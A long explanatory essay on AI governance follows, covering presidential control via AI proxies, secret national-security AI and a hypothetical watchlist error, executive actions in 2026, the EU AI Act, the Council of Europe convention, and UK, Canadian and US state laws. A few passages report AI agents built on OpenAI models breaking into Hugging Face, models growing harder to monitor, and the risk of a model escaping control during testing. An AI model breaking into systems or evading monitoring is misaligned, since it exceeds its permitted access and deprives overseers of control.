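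The proxy might not give the president as much control as Rozenshtein suggests. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a year and gets the president's wishes wrong in 2% of them. A president who checked 50 decisions would find one error on average, and almost 20,000 others would go uncorrected. The staff who train the model could add their own preferences with little risk that the president would notice. The proxy could therefore move power from career officials to a few aides or a supplier, who are also unelected.

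### An opaque system inside a secret programme

Rozenshtein's argument about secrecy draws on Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Her *The Double Black Box*, in Just Security, describes opaque AI systems inside secret national security programmes. The AI system is the inner box, because its users and even its programmers generally can't tell how it reached a recommendation. The outer box is the classification that keeps most people from learning what the programme does.

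Government secrecy and the opacity of AI systems each block the usual way of investigating the other. Outsiders can study an opaque system by comparing its inputs with its outputs, as campaigners did with the French benefits score, but not if both are secret. An investigator with a security clearance can ask officials in a secret programme why they acted, but an official who followed a model's recommendation may not know the reasons for it.

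*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews Deeks's book on the subject and gives examples of what overseers could miss. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know whether AI contributed to an intelligence report or a weapon's failure, so they can't tell which incidents to investigate. Deeks thinks secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even among competent people acting in good faith.

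### Four thousand wrong flags

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a classified AI tool to scan financial and travel records, and the people the tool flags go on a watchlist for extra airport searches. After a software update, the tool starts treating small money transfers to one region as a sign of terrorist financing and wrongly flags 4,000 American citizens. One of them, a nurse who sends money to her grandmother, now misses flights because officers keep searching her.

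The first of the four conditions, that someone learns of the abuse, has probably not been met. The nurse knows about the searches but not the reason for them, because the government usually refuses to say whether someone is on a watchlist. Analysts see thousands of flags that each look plausible. The agency's inspector general could read the files but has received no complaint, because almost nobody knows the tool exists. The congressional intelligence committees may know about the programme but not the update.

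If the nurse suspects a mistake, she will also have difficulty finding someone with the authority to fix it. She can sue, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold the evidence she needs. If the agency belongs to the Pentagon, the defence secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds. The Government Accountability Office can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

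The error gets harder to find over time. The agency may have updated the tool several times before an investigation begins, and unless it kept the old version, nobody can reproduce the mistake. Complying with a court order is also more complicated than usual. A judge might order the agency to remove the nurse from the watchlist, and the agency might comply, but the tool might flag her again that night because her bank records haven't changed. The order also wouldn't cover the other 3,999 people.

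Human mistakes on secret lists have taken years to correct. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She sued, and the government repeatedly invoked state secrets. In January 2014 a judge ordered the government to correct its records. The error was obvious once the court had seen the form, but a mistake by an AI model may leave no such evidence.

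### The case for a stronger executive

Supporters of a unified executive argue that it makes government more democratic, because voters choose a president to carry out a programme. The Texas Standard quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's view that the president must be able to remove subordinates to keep them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". On this view, an AI model that applied the president's priorities in every office would increase accountability.

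There is also a practical case for unified executive control. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, says the federal bureaucracy is very hard to govern, and he expects AI to bring faster services, better compliance and less bias. Unity of command also lets voters know whom to blame, and it matters most during a military attack, when several bodies with different priorities may not agree in time.

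Voters elect Congress as well as the president, and the president has to execute the laws Congress passes, including those he dislikes. If a statute tells an agency to base a decision on scientific evidence, a model trained on the president's speeches may push officials away from what the law requires. A prediction of what the president would want also isn't a decision by the president, and he could take credit for the popular results and blame the software for the rest. Voters can't judge a programme if its existence is secret.

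Rozenshtein replies that bureaucratic friction may protect people from tyranny. That claim is too broad, because a delayed pension payment protects nobody. Friction is worth keeping where it gives someone a chance to notice and object to an unlawful act. The democratic argument is strongest for lawful policies that the public can see, and weakest for the classified work where AI would be hardest to oversee.

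### The power to dismiss independent officials

The Supreme Court adopted much of the unitary theory in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, holding six to three that Congress could not prevent the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a precedent that dozens of independent commissions relied on. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition".

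Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that independent agencies date back to 1887 and that the Constitution does not specifically address removal. She also predicted "chaos" over the questions the majority left open. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers from removal, and the ruling may affect civil servants who might refuse an unlawful order.

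*Slaughter* makes it much harder to create an independent regulator for government AI. If the regulator could issue binding rules or penalties, the president could probably dismiss its members at will. Many existing watchdogs were already vulnerable. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again. Also in January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. Patel discusses Deeks's suggestion of an AI oversight board modeled on that board.

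The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer because it belongs to Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove. A watchdog can therefore be independent of the president if it only investigates and reports, but probably not if it can give orders to agencies.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still take back powers it gave to the commissions, or require a supermajority of a commission's members to approve a decision. Where seats are split between the parties, at least one member from outside the president's party would then have to agree. The supermajority rule would slow the commissions down, but it wouldn't depend on protecting members from dismissal.

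### Judicial deference

The president cannot dismiss judges, but they often defer to the executive on national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry from several mostly Muslim countries after only a limited review of the president's reasons. The D.C. Circuit showed similar caution in Anthropic's case. Exceptions include the Guantánamo ruling in *Boumediene*.

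Courts defer to officials partly because officials have more expertise and information than judges. O'Keefe and his co-authors ask whether this reason will still hold if AI gives judges comparable expertise. It is already weaker when an official relies on a model he can't explain, because the court would be deferring to software rather than to experience. A judge can ask for the tool's error rate and test results without taking over national security policy. Deeks expects the surveillance court to request these details when the government seeks permission to monitor someone, but Patel doubts that it will unless Congress requires the government to provide them.

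### What the executive did in 2026

In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Forethought says some parts of the government will have privileged access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The order binds agencies but not developers, although a company that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse to take part.

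Early access to AI models can help the government find dangers before they are released. It also gives the executive up to a month with a stronger model than Congress or the courts can use. Nonzero calls Trump's new authority over model releases a "time-release power grab", because this advantage would become more valuable as models improve. This is a reason to give congressional and court experts the same access, which would not interfere with safety testing.

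On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of oversight for their models:

- internal controls against dangers such as hacking and biological threats;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to supervise the rest.

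The Accord isn't a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to appoint their internal teams and auditors by 31 December and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These dates make a broken promise easier to notice, but the Accord covers only what companies do and does not show courts or legislatures how the government uses their models.

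Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that they will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has told AI companies to report incidents. The Force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due in February 2027.

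A presidential announcement can't by itself legally require companies to report anything, so any penalty would have to come from agencies with existing powers, such as the FTC. The Force may coordinate federal policy well, but it can't act as an independent check on the president, who can dismiss all four of its leaders.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six functions for it, including setting enforcement priorities and acting as the department's main contact with the Force. None of them concerns the government's own use of AI. Federal prosecutors may have to notify the task force before opening an AI case or bringing charges. This could prevent contradictory prosecutions, but it would also give political appointees an early chance to discourage a case against a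 favoured company.

### Logs, flags and audits

Forethought proposes that agencies log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. In the watchlist example, a useful log would record the version of the tool, the data behind each flag and the official who accepted it. An investigator could then see that the false flags began with the update. Suppliers often can't keep this information because their government contracts require them to retain no data.

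DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein, discusses how a model centred on the Oval Office could affect record-keeping. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can't request White House records until five years after a president leaves office. If a proxy model ran in the White House but steered decisions in every agency, the public could be unable to obtain its logs for years.

Someone also has to review the logs of what agencies' AI systems do. Forethought suggests that AI could search them and automatically send suspicious cases to a court or congressional committee, and O'Keefe and his co-authors ask whether government AI could alert Congress by itself. But if agencies' AI systems took ten million actions a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, overseers would receive 10,000 false alarms daily. A technical office would have to screen most alerts first and pass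 only serious or repeated problems to legislators. Presidents would probably also object to automatic reporting, because they have long claimed the right to control who sees classified information.

Deeks proposes a statute for high-risk national security AI, based on the law for covert action. That law requires the president to approve each operation in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees. Patel points out that a covert operation is a distinct event, whereas an AI system may run continuously and produce a great many results. Congress would therefore have to define what triggers a report. For the watchlist tool, the trigger could be a new use on American citizens, a major update or a sharp rise in flags.

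Forethought also wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security programmes. Extra staff would help only if Congress also gave the auditors access to intelligence records that the president can now withhold. The auditors could run the watchlist tool on the records of people known to be innocent and report its error rate, without publishing how the tool works.

### AI that obeys court orders

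O'Keefe and his co-authors ask whether engineers could design government AI to comply with court orders automatically. A ruling in the nurse's favor might then stop the tool from flagging her again over her transfers. If the judge found the underlying rule unlawful, the order could apply to all 4,000 people at once. A president like Bukele could still announce that he would ignore the ruling, but his government's AI systems would stop carrying out the policy.

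The system would have to verify that an order was genuine, because otherwise anyone who could forge one could shut it down. It would also need to recognise appeals and ask the court about unclear orders. Above all, a statute would have to require the feature, and an outside inspector would have to confirm which model each government agency runs, because a president could otherwise switch to a system without it.

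### Limits in defence and intelligence bills

Congress passes few laws, but it passes defence and intelligence bills every year, and Forethought sees them as the most practical place for limits on government AI. A president may be reluctant to veto military spending over one clause about AI. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has also drawn legislators' attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons.

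The defence bill for fiscal 2027 was still unfinished in mid-November 2026. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and renewed military action against Iran. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with the defence spending bill.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control on 3 January 2027. They will be able to demand information about classified AI much sooner than they can change the law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) counted at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them and their allies. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so they would need up to 35 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. They need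 no Republican votes to hold hearings or issue subpoenas, and the president can't veto either.

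## AI laws built on human rights

Hearings and subpoenas help legislators investigate uses of AI that have already begun. The European Union has tried to act earlier, with a law that makes companies and public bodies consider people's rights before they use AI for important decisions.

### Rights law and safety law

A rights-based law starts from an interest that deserves protection, such as privacy, equal treatment or a fair hearing. Lawmakers ask how AI could damage that interest, then impose duties on whoever could prevent the damage. They also give victims a remedy and a regulator to complain to. Safety law starts from a hazard, such as a boiler that might explode or an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It tries to make accidents rarer and less severe, whoever the victims might be.

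The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Suppose benefits software wrongly rejects 1% of all claims, but 8% of claims from people with foreign names. An engineer might accept a 1% error rate, especially if human clerks made more mistakes, while a discrimination lawyer would object to the 8%. A safety regulator, in turn, has good reason to act on a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, even if nobody can sue because nobody's rights have been violated yet.

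The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines product safety law with the protection of fundamental rights. Under product safety law, manufacturers check their own goods and inspectors can take dangerous ones off the market. The Act applies this approach to AI and treats harm to fundamental rights as a product danger, alongside harm to health and safety. Unlike the GDPR, it creates no right to compensation for individuals.

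### How the EU AI Act works

The Act's duties depend mainly on what people use an AI system for, with separate rules for general-purpose models.

| Category | Examples | Main requirement | Main enforcer | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use them | National authorities | February 2025 |
| High-risk systems | AI for benefits, hiring, policing or asylum | Testing, documentation, logs, human oversight | National authorities | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in regulated products |
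| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must know that they are dealing with AI | National authorities and the AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | The Commission's AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Some of the prohibitions have exceptions. For example, police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but a country can let them use it to look for a missing child or prevent a terrorist attack, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

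Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has also added to the list through a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. In January 2026, the Commission had opened an investigation under a different law after manipulated sexual images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the platform. The AI Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026.

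Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. These duties resemble safety law much more than the rest of the Act does.

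Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations, including those by developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.5 billion for one of these violations. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

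### A welfare office buys a ranking system

Suppose that in 2028 a city's welfare office buys an AI system that ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to contain errors, so that staff can check the most doubtful ones first.

1. The vendor works out whether the system is high-risk. It is if public authorities will use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The vendor might argue that a ranking does none of these things because an official makes the decision.
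2. If the system is high-risk, the vendor checks the training data for bias, documents how the system works, and builds in logs and human controls. It then declares that the system complies and registers it in an EU database. No outside body has to confirm the declaration for this type of system.
3. Before using the system, the office carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups this could affect, what harm they could suffer, who will supervise the system and how people can complain. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority but doesn't need the authority's approval.
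4. The office has trained staff oversee the rankings, keeps the logs for at least six months and tells claimants that AI contributes to decisions about them.
5. A claimant with three part-time jobs ranks near the top, and an official stops her payments. She can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.
6. She can also complain to the authority, which can demand the documentation and order the vendor to fix or withdraw the system. To get her payments back, however, she has to appeal against the official's decision under national law.

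Telling claimants about the system would be a real improvement, since British asylum seekers never learn that a model has summarised their interviews. The impact assessment could also catch mistakes before they affect thousands of people, although an office eager to save money may not check carefully. The Commission is drafting a compulsory template for the assessment and, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, is accepting comments on it until 15 January 2027.

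Six months is a short time to keep logs. Robodebt lasted more than four years, and an office that deleted its logs every six months would have destroyed most of the evidence by the time a court ruled. The 2024 text is also weak on older systems, because it gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply.

The Act would probably not have applied to Robodebt at all. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, as Robodebt's did. For the same reason, the Act may not have covered the Arkansas care-hours algorithm. A welfare office could avoid the Act's duties for high-risk AI by choosing simpler, rule-based software, even if that software makes worse decisions.

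### The Commission's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines. It used these powers for the first time on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal information requests. The first asked developers about the security of their models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, which reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance.

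The safety questions had some urgency because AI agents running on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development, in July. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent incidents. Uuk reports that it asked how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

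The Commission had announced no fines under these powers by 24 November. In an open letter to EU leaders that month, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to go beyond asking questions and, where necessary, evaluate models, remove them from the market and fine their developers. They also complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

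Checking those declarations requires staff, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. The unit can get help from a panel of 60 independent experts. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* mentions a new tool for whistleblowers, which could be valuable because employees often know about a problem long before a regulator does.

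### The military and national-security exclusion

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor. But if an intelligence service lends its facial recognition software to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act covers that use.

Civil liberties groups, including European Digital Rights, fought this exclusion while the Act was being negotiated. Critics consider it the largest gap in the Act because armies and intelligence agencies have the greatest power over individuals and already face the least outside scrutiny. If a European intelligence agency ran the watchlist tool that wrongly flagged 4,000 people, it would not have to register the tool, assess its effects on their rights or tell them about it. Governments also have broad freedom to decide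 what counts as national security, and some might include surveillance of journalists or environmental protesters.

EU lawmakers had a legal reason for the exclusion, because under the EU's founding treaty national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state. But it isn't clear that they had to make it so broad. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when it orders telephone companies to store customers' data.

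The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to intelligence agencies, so someone who learns that an agency has spied on her can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights. But the exclusion removes the duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing and impact assessments. These duties matter most for secret systems, because people rarely discover that such a system has harmed them.

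### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024) is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Countries that join the treaty must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must set up independent oversight and make sure people can complain and get enough information to contest decisions in which AI played a substantial part. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

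One article is unusual because it protects institutions rather than individuals. It requires countries to adopt measures that seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. Few other AI laws address the use of AI to concentrate power so directly. However, the measures only have to "seek to ensure" this outcome, so a government could take modest steps and claim to have complied.

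The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, countries can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act.

The convention doesn't cover national defence. Countries also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The AI Act's exclusion has no condition as strict as this, but a country that doesn't have to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies won't have to report on them either.

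The convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification doesn't count toward those three. If four more signatories ratified the convention in December 2026, at least three of them member states, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

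Even then, no court would enforce the convention directly. Countries would report on their progress within two years, discuss problems at meetings and settle disputes by negotiation. Any country could leave on three to four months' notice. The convention would probably affect national law most, since governments that ratify it need statutes and regulators to carry it out.

### Proposals in Britain

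Britain has no general AI law and relies on at least 13 existing regulators. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended replacing this approach with a comprehensive AI bill. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that existing law mostly applies to whoever deploys an AI system, not to the company that built it, and that regulators can't test a system before its release or block the release.

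The committee wants a single independent regulator that could do both. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need prior approval, so a British equivalent of the welfare office would have to wait for permission rather than just file an assessment. The regulator could also order remedies for individuals, sparing them an expensive lawsuit. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the government's AI Security Institute, which currently depends on voluntary cooperation.

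British regulators were less keen on this plan. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that they argued for better coordination between specialist regulators, because AI in a hospital raises different problems from AI on a social network. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said lack of money was the greatest obstacle. Her commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as equivalent to a 35% cut.

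More money would help existing regulators enforce discrimination law, but neither money nor coordination would give any of them the power to stop a dangerous system before release. The committee's case for new powers is therefore stronger than its case for putting them all in one body.

*AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) states that the government was expected to reply to the committee by 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

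### Canada's strategy

Canada published its "AI for All" strategy in June 2026, after failing to pass a comprehensive AI law. The strategy relies on public investment, safety institutions, voluntary codes and a few planned laws against specific harms, such as sexual deepfakes. Canada's strictest existing rules apply to the federal government's own automated decisions. An agency must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it automates decisions about individuals, and it must give those people notice, reasons and a way to challenge the result.

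Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* recommends this approach to other medium-sized countries. It argues that the amount of regulation matters less than whether the law also limits the government's power over AI. It considers the United States far from lightly regulated, because the executive used contracts and export controls against Anthropic quickly and with wide discretion. Canada's rules for its own agencies, by contrast, are public and reviewable.

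This is a useful way to compare countries, and it explains why a government without an AI statute can still have substantial power over AI companies. But the Canadian rules are a directive from a cabinet committee, which can change them without a vote in Parliament. As Just Security acknowledges, no Canadian authority has clear responsibility for overseeing private companies' AI, and the companies' compliance is largely voluntary. A Canadian wrongly refused a loan by a bank's AI model would have to rely on older privacy and discrimination laws.

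### Does rights law miss the largest dangers?

Critics argue that rights-based laws deal with harms to identifiable people and neglect disasters that could affect everyone. Just Security's essay claims that none of the approaches in the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan properly governs the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. The essay calls the EU's rules on systemic risk "thin". An individual complaint would also come too late to prevent a harm such as a pandemic.

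Human rights law can require governments to act before anyone complains. The right to life obliges European governments to protect people from serious dangers that the governments know about. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change, a danger that affects everyone and lies partly in the future. The Court let an association bring the case but rejected the claims of four individual women, which suggests that it can adapt its procedures to collective harm. A British committee went further and recommended a ban on developing very powerful AI systems that might evade human control.

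A more serious weakness in the existing laws is when they start to apply. The AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, yet a model can escape control during a test. The Council of Europe's convention has a better rule. It exempts research unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it could cover an experiment in which AI agents might break into other people's computers.

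The criticism is stronger for the concentration of power. Suppose that one company gradually took over the software for a country's benefits, tax and court systems, and that every product was accurate, unbiased and well documented. Each product could pass its impact assessment, and no individual would have a complaint. The government might still become unable to function without the company. Impact assessments cover one system at a time, so they are a poor way to detect this dependence.

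### The cost of rules and the lack of fines

The other common criticism is that Europe's rules slow innovation while regulators barely enforce them. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Together, that is 5% to 9% of the price, which a large vendor could absorb more easily than a start-up. The Commission wanted the law, so its estimate may be too low.

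The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their full cost or benefits. Europe had far fewer large technology companies than the United States long before the Act existed, so it is hard to blame the Act for the gap. Because of the delays, companies that prepared early gain nothing from doing so, and people who deal with a welfare office wait longer for protection.

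The complaint about enforcement is fair so far, but the AI Office has had its powers for only about four months. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI predicts that the first three to six months will probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission is also under pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

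Judging by the GDPR, fines can take much longer than six months. France's regulator fined Google €50 million in January 2019, about eight months after the GDPR began to apply, but Ireland's regulator did not fine Meta €1.2 billion until 2023. Such a delay would be more damaging under the AI Act, because a developer may replace the model several times before the case ends.

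## Elections, legislatures and the US states

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Americans who want frontier developers to have binding duties must elect members of Congress or state legislators who will impose them. Voters can't remove a company's directors, so vertical accountability applies to companies only through the laws that elected legislators pass.

### From voter concern to a binding duty

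Public concern has to survive five stages before it changes what a developer must do.

1. Enough voters care about AI to make candidates take positions on it.
2. Candidates who favour regulation win.
3. A committee takes up their bill and sends it to the full chamber.
4. Both chambers pass the same text, which in the US Senate usually takes 60 votes out of 100, and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto.
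5. An agency or attorney general finds violations and punishes them.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey of Americans in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. But people who hold that view can still choose candidates based on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

Committees can hold up a bill even when both parties support it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11. The Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.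 Any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Enforcement can also fail. In 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", said it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the state shut down its automatic permit system after the campaign group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits.

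A proposal that is likely to pass each of the five stages can still be unlikely to pass all of them. If the chance of success at each stage were 70%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a proposal would become an enforced duty about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If ten states each had that 17% chance independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 84%. Developers sell in every state, so a single large state can change how they behave nationwide. Companies that oppose regulation care so much about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because one federal statute could undo the successes of every state.

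### The fight over state AI laws

Republican leaders in Congress first tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws, as a clause in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. That November, Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, called for a similar ban in the annual defence bill (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025), but that attempt also failed.

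Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. But a president can't cancel a state law by decree, because federal law overrides state law only if it comes from the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or an agency using powers that Congress gave it. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

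The White House had more success with political pressure. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and let whistleblowers sue. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had approved HB 286 without dissent, but it never became law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the Senate, while Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, says that Fiefia withdrew it. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill next session. Defying the White House on AI evidently didn't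 stop him from winning, though primary voters may have had other reasons to choose him.

On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Lennett (2026) notes in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that states would keep their general consumer and child protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The framework also opposed creating a federal AI regulator.

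Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May, while xAI's lawsuit was pending. The new law relies mainly on notice to the people affected, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may not have been the main reason for the change, because Polis had voiced doubts about the original act on the day he signed it.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, which describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under the established doctrine of implied preemption, courts set aside a state law if, for example, nobody could obey both it and a federal law. But the doctrine requires a conflicting federal law, and Congress has passed no general rules on bias in AI. Trump's executive order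 had pointed to the FTC's power to punish deceptive business practices, but it is hard to see why a ban on deceiving customers would stop a company from testing its software for discrimination.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. The computing threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Hendrix reports that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper think the federal draft of June 2026 borrowed from all three states.

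| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal draft, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Similar to California's | Safety framework, and the results of risk assessments before release |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every six months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
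| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No separate protection | Protection for AI employees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not law; audits and disclosure would expire after three years |

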